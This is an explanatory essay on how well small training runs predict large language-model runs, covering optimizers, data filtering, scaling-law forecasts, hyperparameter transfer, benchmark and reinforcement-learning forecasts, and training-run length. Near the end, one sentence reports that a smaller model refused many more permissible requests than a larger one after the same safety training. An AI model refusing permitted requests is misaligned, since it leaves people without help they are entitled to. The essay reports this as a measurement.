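An optimizer is the algorithm that uses a model's mistakes to adjust its parameters. The standard one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer ones such as Muon treat many of a layer's parameters as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and adjust them together. Researchers had claimed that various new optimizers could train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

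*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. Every optimizer was carefully tuned, since some of the gains claimed for the alternatives came from comparisons with badly tuned AdamW baselines. To match the loss of the best alternatives, AdamW would have needed 1.4 times as many training tokens on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as many on the largest. The largest models averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon, one of the alternatives, so the remaining advantage in loss did not appear in the benchmark scores. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

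This looks like the shrinking method in the table because the speedup fell as models grew, but it also rose when each model trained on more tokens per parameter. The main experiments used between 20 and 160 tokens per parameter, and the prediction for 7 billion parameters assumed 20. Beam used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, so a forecast based on model size alone could easily be wrong for a model like that. Muon was the best optimizer when data was relatively scarce, but another called Soap overtook it when there was more.

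Others doubted that the speedup had to shrink. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a speedup of about 1.4 for the optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo on models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the size of the model. Without the right adjustment, the speedup quickly disappeared as models grew. They suspected that earlier results conflicted mainly because researchers had chosen hyperparameters differently, but they could not fully reconcile those studies.

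Some of the original team later found a partial remedy, described in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). They focused on weight decay, which limits parameter size only indirectly. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the overall magnitude of each parameter matrix and of each change to it, so training mainly alters the matrix's direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon had a speedup of about 10% with ordinary weight decay and 20–30% with Hyperball. The gap widened with longer training.

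The researchers also trained models of 8 billion parameters, where Muon with Hyperball ended with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. They chose the hyperparameters for both runs by hand, so this comparison is less reliable than those between smaller models. Still, when a method's gain shrinks from one model size to the next, the cause may be how researchers scaled the method up, and they may be able to recover some of the gain.

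### When filtering stops helping

Filtering the training data is another example. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a model with enough compute would do better when trained on unfiltered web text. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the text and the strictest about 2%. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the text as often as necessary.

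Unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with it than with any of the five filtered versions. A 15-million-parameter model showed no sign, even after 100 billion tokens of training, that unfiltered text would overtake the four less strictly filtered versions.

This makes sense if small models lack the capacity to separate useful text from rubbish and need a filter to do it for them. Larger models can do more of the sorting themselves and also learn from useful material that a filter would have removed. The researchers tested this by adding documents with shuffled words to the training data. These made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but most of the mixtures containing them improved a 330-million-parameter model after enough training. Shuffled text still carries some information, since a shuffled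 sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together.

Frontier laboratories probably shouldn't stop filtering yet. With larger samples, models needed disproportionately more training before unfiltered text gave better results. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this to a 240-trillion-token collection and estimated that training on all of it would outperform RefinedWeb, a widely used filtering recipe, at around 10³⁰ FLOP. This is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They didn't study mixture-of-experts models, synthetic data or post-training, any of which could move the crossover point.

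For now, the lesson is mainly about how strictly to filter. In Reflection AI's tests for Beam, the larger models also did best with looser filtering. A team that picked a filter using only its smallest models would have thrown away text that the final model could use.

### Problems that appear only in large runs

Training can also become unstable at larger scales, making loss rise abruptly, so a method that looks good in every small run may ruin an expensive large one. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) starts from reports by teams whose large models became unstable with hyperparameters that had worked in smaller ones.

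One cause lies in the attention mechanism, which gives earlier tokens scores, called logits, and converts these scores into the share of attention each token receives. If the scores grow too large, nearly all the attention can go to one token, and training may break down. A second problem is that the scores behind the model's final predictions can drift away from the probabilities they are meant to represent.

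The researchers found that small models have the same problems when the learning rate is high enough, and that remedies developed for large models also work in small ones. In two cases, they could also predict instability from how certain internal quantities grew with scale. A laboratory may therefore be able to look for some of these failures by deliberately stressing small models. The study doesn't establish that every failure in a large run has a small-scale equivalent.

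Small-scale tests can also miss the value of a method that improves stability. A change that prevents large models from failing would have almost no effect on a small model that would have trained successfully anyway. Relatedly, Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules they tested saved little compute but made training more reliable. An acceptance rule based only on compute efficiency would undervalue such methods, so laboratories have good reason to judge stability separately.

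### Reinforcement learning and the need for a capable base model

Reinforcement learning depends on scale for a different reason. The model learns from its successful attempts, and a small model may not produce any. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematical problem and a program checks each answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the model has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance, that falls to about 1%, and nearly all the compute used on the problem will be wasted.

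A very effective reinforcement-learning method could therefore look useless on a weak base model. Training the weak model on easier problems helps, but those problems may not teach the same skills. Forethought also reports that the performance of small models trained with reinforcement learning levels off well below that of larger models trained for longer. It cites no specific studies for this and calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

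Reinforcement learning would be difficult to test cleanly across model sizes because it comes after data selection, pretraining and midtraining, and a small model could differ from a large one in all of these. The most important benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. They can compare pretraining methods by their loss curves, but they have no equally good curve for reinforcement learning.

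### Did the biggest advances need big experiments?

Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances in language models needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab divided advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at small scale and keep helping, perhaps even more, at larger scales. Compute-dependent advances help only when a lot of compute is used, and otherwise make little difference or even hurt performance.

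The team sorted advances partly by reviewing the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek model families. If a method appeared only in the largest models, they took this as a sign it was compute-dependent. They then tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5. According to the team's preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the compute-dependent ones either had no effect or made the small model slightly worse. Josephson credits compute-dependent advances, chiefly the transformer and its derivatives, with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far.

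One of his main examples is multi-query attention. A transformer's attention has many parallel parts, called heads. When the model generates text, each head normally stores its own information about every earlier token, and the model has to read all of it from memory for each new token. In multi-query attention, the heads share one set of stored information. With 32 heads, this cuts the memory needed for that information to 1/32 of the usual amount. The team measured a gain of 1 in training, which means no improvement. They classed the method as compute-dependent because its savings became important as models grew.

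But the test measured loss, and multi-query attention is designed to reduce the memory and time needed for inference (running a finished model). It gives the model slightly less information to work with, so there is no reason to expect it to lower loss at any size. The right test would have measured memory use or generation speed. An engineer can also calculate the memory saving for a large model from its design, without training one. Multi-query attention seems to be the only compute-dependent method that the team tested directly, so the experiment offers little evidence that important gains in loss don't show up in small models.

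The transformer also doesn't fit the classification neatly. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its gain was already 7.9 in models trained with around 10¹⁵ FLOP, and it grew with scale. Josephson's definition counts an advance as compute-independent if it helps at small scale and helps more at large scale. The transformer's full value depended on compute, but a very small experiment could have shown that it was better.

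Josephson acknowledges that he tested only one small model, measured loss rather than usefulness, and relied heavily on published work for the classification. He also discusses Tom Davidson's objection that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory might now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. Runs of that size may be enough to identify a compute-dependent advance without a full frontier run.

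The two positions are fairly close in practice, since under both a laboratory can find large gains in runs well below the size of its final one. They differ on how much compute the laboratory needs before it can find them. The transformer supports Davidson's position, but it is unrepresentative, because a method with an enormous gain is easier to spot than one like the growing method in the table. The historical record is also poor evidence of how many methods start at 0.9 and would have reached 2.7, because researchers rarely publish ideas that failed their first test, and almost nobody goes back to scale them up.

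## How well do small runs predict large ones?

Whether a laboratory can judge an idea using models far below full size depends on what it needs to know. Researchers use small models to make four kinds of forecast, and success at one kind is weak evidence of success at the others.

| What researchers want to know | Usual method |
|---|---|
| What loss will the planned run reach? | Fit a scaling law to smaller runs and extend the curve |
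| Which of two methods will be better? | Train models with both at several sizes and compare them |
| Which hyperparameters should the large run use? | Tune small models and adjust the settings by a rule |
| How will the finished model score on a benchmark? | Forecast a loss, then convert it into a score |

Companies mostly publicise their forecasts of loss, but a scaling ladder depends more on comparing methods correctly.

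### Forecasting the loss of a planned run

The best-known early demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Soon after GPT-4's training began, staff accurately forecast its final loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Their curve had the same form as Beam's baseline. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar success at DeepSeek, which forecast the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute.

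Reflection AI reports that its recipe scaled predictably over four orders of magnitude of compute, judged by loss on its own collections of code and web text. It shows this in a chart but gives no figure for the error. The four orders of magnitude span the range from the smallest test run to Beam itself. If every test run used Beam's ratio of tokens to parameters, the largest used about a fifteenth of Beam's compute, so Reflection AI had to extrapolate only a little more than one order of magnitude.

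*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact figures. It describes a public platform for testing changes to model architecture, with two baseline designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. The researchers trained models of each design at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and fitted scaling laws. They then trained four more models with about two to ten times the largest budget, without refitting the curves.

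| Design | Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.634 | 2.629 | +0.18% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.550 | 2.542 | +0.31% |
| OLMo3 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.605 | 2.613 | −0.30% |
| OLMo3 | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.477 | 2.489 | −0.49% |

The forecasts were worse for models trained unusually long for their size. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens, or 130 to 160 tokens per parameter, whereas the ladder runs at that size had used at most 14. For Qwen3.5, the scaling law overestimated the loss of all eleven runs, by about 1% on average. For OLMo3, the error in the single run was 0.6%. These runs used at most 50% more compute than the largest model in the table, but their ratio of tokens to parameters was far outside the range used to fit the curves.

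Forecasts also get worse the further they extrapolate, because irreducible loss is hard to measure. In the opening section's example, loss was 2.60 at 10²¹ FLOP and 2.40 at 10²², and 1.60 of it was irreducible. A curve with an irreducible loss of 1.50 can pass through the same two points. At 10²³ FLOP, the two curves give 2.240 and 2.236, a difference slightly larger than Reflection AI would attribute to chance. At 10²⁶ they give 1.928 and 1.903. This gap of 0.024 is larger than the reduction in loss from doubling the compute.

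The choice of formula matters too, though no formula is best for everything. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares two common ones: a power law in compute, like Beam's, and a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study that treats model size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The benchmark lets anyone estimate the result of a new run in seconds, using a statistical predictor fitted to the results of training about 1,000 language models of up to a billion parameters. Each extrapolation method could use only runs below 10¹⁹ FLOP and had to forecast the best loss at 20 times that compute.

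The Chinchilla formula forecast loss better overall, but the power law did better for language models when an adaptive search had chosen the small runs. The power law was also more reliable for forecasting the best model size. Different sets of Chinchilla coefficients can fit the losses almost equally well and still imply different best model sizes. The predictor's ranking of unseen language-model runs had a correlation of 0.95 with their real order. The predictor is probably accurate enough to identify a bad extrapolation method, but not to separate two methods whose errors differ by a fraction of a percent.

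### Finding a scaling law in tiny models

A wrong scaling law can be expensive. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than data. Developers then trained several large models, including GPT-3, on too little text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced much of the disagreement to how the teams had counted parameters, raised the learning rate at the start of training and tuned hyperparameters, all of which affect small models most. Many researchers decided that scaling laws based on models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable.

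Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning instead. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 million to 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they trained many models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and used the best results. The number of attempts made an enormous difference:

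| Configurations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too much noise to fit a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Other factors mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, but the law was recognisable even without this.

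Small models need so many attempts because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Trying four random configurations therefore gives about a 28% chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. An unlucky search at one size makes the loss there look too high, which can distort the whole curve if it includes only a few sizes.

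Lourie and colleagues also estimate γ, the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter near the best settings. The expected error after M random attempts shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), so making four times as many attempts halves the error when γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ is 1. Their estimates of γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

Small models take little enough compute to tune thoroughly. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU. If data grows in proportion to model size, a single billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters, or 1,024 runs at 34 million.

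The laws extrapolated well from 34 million parameters to 268 million, about one order of magnitude in model size and nearly two in compute if data grew at the same rate. When the researchers fitted laws to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. More tuning makes each point more accurate, but researchers still can't determine where a curve will flatten out when all their models are far from that level.

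Even the test models had fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, the size below which Reflection AI found little signal. Poor tuning may partly explain the weak signal, but Reflection AI was also testing changes to training data, which Lourie and colleagues' method doesn't cover.

### When a 1% error is too large

In the opening section's example, the old method reaches a loss of 1.93 at 10²⁶ FLOP. A 1% error in forecasting that loss is about 0.019, almost as much as the 0.021 reduction from doubling the laboratory's compute. A method with a compute-efficiency gain of 1.3 would lower the loss by only about 0.008. A gain of 1.05, roughly the smallest that Reflection AI could distinguish from chance, would lower it by less than 0.002, about a twelfth of the forecasting error.

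Small runs can still rank two methods correctly when both forecasts are wrong. If both are 0.02 too high, the difference between them is correct. Similar errors are quite likely when the two models share their data and most of their design, since whatever throws off one forecast will tend to throw off the other. Suppose each forecast is typically off by 0.02. The difference between them would typically be off by about 0.028 if the errors were unrelated, but by only about 0.003 if the errors had a correlation of 0.99.

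Sometimes the errors don't cancel. In the eleven long Qwen3.5 runs, the scaling law's error ranged from 0.07% to 1.73% and was generally larger at higher learning rates, while the final losses were all within 1% of the best one. The configuration with the lowest forecast loss was the worst of the eleven, and the best had a learning rate nearly four times as high. Runs with lower learning rates were ahead for much of training and fell behind only in the final phase, so a researcher who stopped the comparison early would also have chosen badly.

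Small runs alone can't establish that a comparison will hold at a larger size. König and colleagues treat this as a question of external validity, the social science term for whether a finding applies outside the setting of the experiment. Repeating a small test a hundred times makes its result more certain only for small models. Checking whether it holds for larger models requires training them, which is a good reason to keep some of the larger runs in a ladder even if the smaller ones have predicted well in the past.

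### Where should the normalisation layers go?

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the model within a steady range. The field had taken almost three years to settle this. The original transformer of 2017 placed the layers after each block's output was added to the main signal (post-norm). This made training delicate, so in 2018 two researchers moved the layers in front of each block (pre-norm). A 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training text. The question wasn't really settled until 2020, when a theoretical analysis explained how pre-norm improves the start of training.

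The new experiment used 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models, at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. In total, it took less compute than five runs of a one-billion-parameter model would. The researchers fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest.

The researchers also checked whether comparing the curves could be misleading. Post-norm was harder to tune throughout. As pre-norm models grew, their runs clustered near the best achievable loss, but many post-norm runs still settled near a worse one. On several easy benchmarks, models with the same loss had similar scores regardless of design, so loss was a fair basis for comparison. Pre-norm models scaled better over the sizes tested.

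The forecast for much larger models depended on whether the researchers assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss. Pre-norm stayed ahead under that assumption, but when each design could have its own irreducible loss, the curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake it. The researchers preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where they had measurements.

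This agrees with the field's eventual choice, but the researchers already knew that choice. Hindsight could have influenced how they weighed the several pieces of evidence, particularly since one reasonable way of extending the curves gives the opposite answer. A harder test would be to use the approach on an open question, publish the conclusion and then train the large models.

### Carrying hyperparameters to a larger model

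The best learning rate usually falls as a model gets wider, and trying many values on the largest model would defeat the purpose of small tests. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, builds the adjustment for width into the model so that a learning rate tuned on a small model can be reused on a larger one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues described how to use it in *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer* (2021).

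Each unit in a layer adds up signals that arrive through its connections to the layer below. Training changes these connections in a coordinated way, so the effects accumulate. If the layer below is 16 times as wide, the same learning rate can change the unit's output about 16 times as much. With an optimizer such as Adam, μP divides the learning rate for these connections by 16. It also rescales the connections' starting values and the model's final output. A training step then has a similar effect at every width, and the best setting for a narrow model stays close to the best one for a wide model.

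Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published results, and tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining. The theory behind this transfer mainly concerns model width, though, and later researchers have worked on extending the approach to depth, batch size and training length.

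Researchers can also find the best settings at several sizes and fit a formula to them, as Reflection AI did for Beam. The formulas that Wang and colleagues fitted missed the best measured learning rate by an average of 35% for Qwen3.5 and 23% for OLMo3, even within the range of the runs used to fit them. For the long Qwen3.5 runs, the best learning rate was 3.6 times the predicted one. Wang and colleagues recommend using the formula only as the starting point for a search. Their own search, which also covered a later stage of training on long texts, used about eleven times as much compute as one run with the chosen settings.

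Large models are more forgiving, according to Lourie and colleagues, who think this is why so many transfer methods work reasonably well. Still, the best and worst of the eleven Qwen3.5 runs differed by 0.024 in loss, which is worth roughly 25% more compute, judging by how quickly loss fell between the two Qwen3.5 runs in the table above. If a team didn't notice that a new method needed a different learning rate from the old one, the mismatch could easily hide a 10% gain.

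Hyperparameters also interact. In one part of *ScAn-Bench*, a simple method extrapolated each hyperparameter separately with a straight-line fit. For models that match images with text, this did not account for how the hyperparameters of the model's two halves depend on each other, and the recommended configuration performed very badly.

### Choosing training data

Researchers can compare architectures by their loss as long as the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. When the data differs, equal loss no longer implies similar abilities, so data experiments often rely on benchmarks.

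*DataDecide* (Magnusson, 2025) describes an unusually large test of such experiments by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 researchers trained models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark results in small models also did so at 1 billion parameters. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

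There are 300 pairs of 25 collections, so 80% accuracy means about 60 mistakes. Accuracy is probably lower for closely matched collections, since some pairs presumably differ so much that any reasonable test would rank them correctly. The researchers also tried eight kinds of scaling law, and none gave better decisions for the same compute. Scaling laws should help when one collection starts behind another and then overtakes it. In these experiments, either that was uncommon or the extra error from extrapolation cancelled the benefit.

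The ranking of training methods can reverse as models get larger. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared repeating good text with having another model paraphrase it, as ways to continue training when that text runs out. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and estimated the most fresh text each approach could replace. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was better above about 190 million. A team that tested only 30-million-parameter models would have picked the wrong approach for much larger models.

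The crossover may depend on which model writes the paraphrases. Qin and colleagues used one 1.7-billion-parameter model for all of them, and paraphrases from a stronger model might stay useful for longer. Their prediction that paraphrasing will be ineffective from 7 billion parameters upwards is also an extrapolation to more than ten times the size of the largest model they tested.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

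Predicting a benchmark score is harder than ranking two collections of text. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues first used the Chinchilla formula to predict a model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. They then converted this loss into a predicted percentage of questions answered correctly, using an S-shaped curve that is flat where models guess at random and flattens again near their best performance.

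Their ladder had 16 models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Together these used less than 1% of the compute needed for the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts for the larger target were:

| Benchmark | Forecast score | Actual score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
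| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

The forecasts for the two ARC benchmarks, which consist of school science questions, were wrong at both steps. The predicted loss was too high, and the conversion then gave a score that was too low even for that loss. Yet Magnusson reports that ARC-Easy was one of the two benchmarks on which small models were best at ranking training data, with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Small runs can therefore help choose between two options on a benchmark even when they are poor at forecasting how well either will do.

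These eight benchmarks were also relatively favourable cases. Bhagia and colleagues left out two others because scores on them didn't improve steadily across the ladder. They also judged answers by the probability the model assigned to each one, because models can't reliably answer with a letter such as A or B until they have several billion parameters. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

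Some failed predictions are due more to the benchmark than to the model. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. It defines noise as how much one model's score varies near the end of training, relative to that model's average. For one model with a billion parameters, scores on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 saved versions, enough to reverse a close comparison.

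"Signal and Noise" measured how widely a benchmark separates the scores of different models (signal) and how much one model's score varies between saved versions (noise). Neither quantity alone predicted well whether small models would rank training data correctly, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with ranking accuracy across benchmarks. Noise in the large model's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the error of scaling-law forecasts. This noise may also limit how accurate a forecast can be, since a score that moves by two points between saved versions has no exact value to predict.

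Researchers can improve these predictions by averaging scores across several saved versions of a model or dropping the noisiest questions. They can also measure the probability a model assigns to correct answers instead of the share it gets right. A small model may fail every programming problem but still assign higher probability to correct programs as it improves. In the Ai2 experiments, this change made two programming benchmarks useful for choosing data, whereas rankings based on accuracy had been no better than chance.

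None of this helps predict an ability that small models show no trace of. Trends can also reverse. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which models had been getting worse as they grew until GPT-4 did much better. A laboratory can avoid most of these problems if it is only comparing architectures, because it can rank them on loss, but it can't avoid them if it needs to predict whether its next model will have a particular dangerous ability.

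### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because researchers usually measure its progress by the share of attempts that succeed, which can't rise above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025):

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (H/C)^B)

R is the success rate after using compute C, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. H is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual improvement, and B controls how steep the curve is. In this invented example, two methods start at 20% and have a B of 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 60% and an H of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 70% and an H of 3,000.

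| Compute used (GPU-hours) | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 58.5% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 68.5% |

A researcher who stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast method. With enough measurements to estimate both ceilings, she could see that the slow one would win. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices changed the ceiling, while many others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it.

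In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement-learning training for an 8-billion-parameter model correctly forecast the model's performance at 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, the curve was extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These forecasts are useful to a team deciding whether to continue a run, but they cover only a two- or threefold increase in compute for the same model, and performance on problems similar to those in training. They don't establish that tests on a small model can identify the best reinforcement-learning method for a much larger one.

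The ceiling is as hard to estimate as irreducible loss, and for the same reason. Reflection AI reports that Beam's abilities kept improving throughout its reinforcement learning with no sign of a plateau, so a curve fitted to the results would give little information about where the improvement will end.

Model size can also change the results of post-training. Reflection AI used the same safety-training setup on models of 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, and the larger one refused 48.7% fewer permissible requests. A team with only the smaller model might have spent weeks correcting a problem that scaling up would have nearly halved.

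## How long do training and release take?

A method that has passed every rung of a scaling ladder is still months from release. Outsiders know more about how long pretraining takes than about how long the later stages take, because many companies have published their pretraining times.

### Pretraining runs

The cost formula that Denain and Wu used gives the chip-hours a training run needs, and dividing these by the number of chips gives the run's length. A laboratory that wants to use more compute can therefore train for longer or use more and faster chips. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when they appeared. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

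Epoch AI also keeps a table of training times for notable models, which includes these:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
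| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Most of this increase in run length came before GPT-4. All six models in the full table that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (the last four above, Mistral Large and Nemotron-4 340B) took between 89 and 104 days to train. If run length had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days. Instead, xAI trained it with nearly 17 times GPT-4's compute in slightly less time than GPT-4 took.

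For at least two years, the companies in this group seem to have scaled up by adding computing power while keeping their runs about the same length. The table covers only six models and ends in July 2025, so the largest runs of 2026 could be longer.

Reflection AI recently pretrained Beam in less than four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. But Beam is well below the largest class of model. Its pretraining used about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. By Epoch's estimate, xAI used more compute on Grok 3 each day than Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam.

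Beam's chips ran at 21% of their peak speed, so doubling that share would have halved the training time. Interruptions took up relatively little time. By the end of the run, goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, had reached 92.3%. A company with fewer chips can take much longer to train a model, even if the model needs less compute. LG AI Research's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days, more than four times as long as Beam, although it used about a fifth less compute.

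### Reinforcement learning takes weeks too

Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 chips, or roughly 294,000 chip-days, compared with at most 172,000 chip-days for pretraining. The two runs together took nearly two months, not counting midtraining.

Extra chips help less here than in pretraining, because the model has to finish an attempt before it can learn from the result. Reflection AI ran 110,000 attempts at once and completed just over 100 million in four weeks, or about 41 a second. If it ran that many the whole time, an average attempt lasted around 45 minutes. More chips would allow more attempts at once, but each one would still take about as long.

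The company reduced the waiting by training asynchronously, which means the model learned from finished attempts while others were still running. Without such a system, thousands of chips could sit idle until the slowest attempt ended. Sending the updated parameters to the chips that generated the attempts took 12 seconds.

### How long is it worth training for?

There is an economic argument against training runs much longer than about nine months. Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and each run must use the methods and chips available when it begins. Starting earlier gives more training time but means using worse methods and chips.

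Let T be the length of the run in years and g the rate at which methods and chips improve. If the run starts T years before the deadline, its tools are worse than those at the deadline by a factor of e^(−gT). The amount of useful training is therefore proportional to:

T × e^(−gT)

The derivative with respect to T is (1 − gT) × e^(−gT). This is zero when gT = 1, so the best length is:

T = 1/g

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. In continuous terms, these rates add up:

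g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year

T = 1/1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

Starting a training run a day earlier means giving up a day's progress in methods and chips, which is worth about 0.38%. For a three-month run, the extra day adds 1.1% to the training time, so starting earlier is well worthwhile. For an 8.6-month run, it adds only 0.38%, so the laboratory gains nothing by starting earlier.

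The formula also gives the cost of choosing another length:

| Length of run | Useful training, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A laboratory gains very little by extending a training run from six months to 8.6. Even a three-month run gives two-thirds of the maximum, and 50% more chips would make up the difference. This may partly explain why the largest runs stayed near three months.

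Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit on the length of training runs is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It expected frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it would not reach 8.6 months until about April 2028. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit, because a laboratory would lose more by committing early.

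How long training takes depends heavily on what a laboratory can change after a run has begun. Epoch AI's *The longest training run*, the original version of the argument, found that the best runs last less than three months if the laboratory cannot upgrade its hardware during the run, and less than 1.2 years if it can. With the newer estimates, the limit for a laboratory that could replace its chips freely would be 1/ln 3 years, or nearly 11 months, because it would have to consider only algorithmic progress.

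Engineers regularly save a copy of a model during training, and a reader of the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* pointed out that they can resume from it even after changing the learning method. In practice, a run can incorporate some improvements, such as new data, but not others, such as a new architecture. If it could incorporate all of them, there would be no reason to delay the run.

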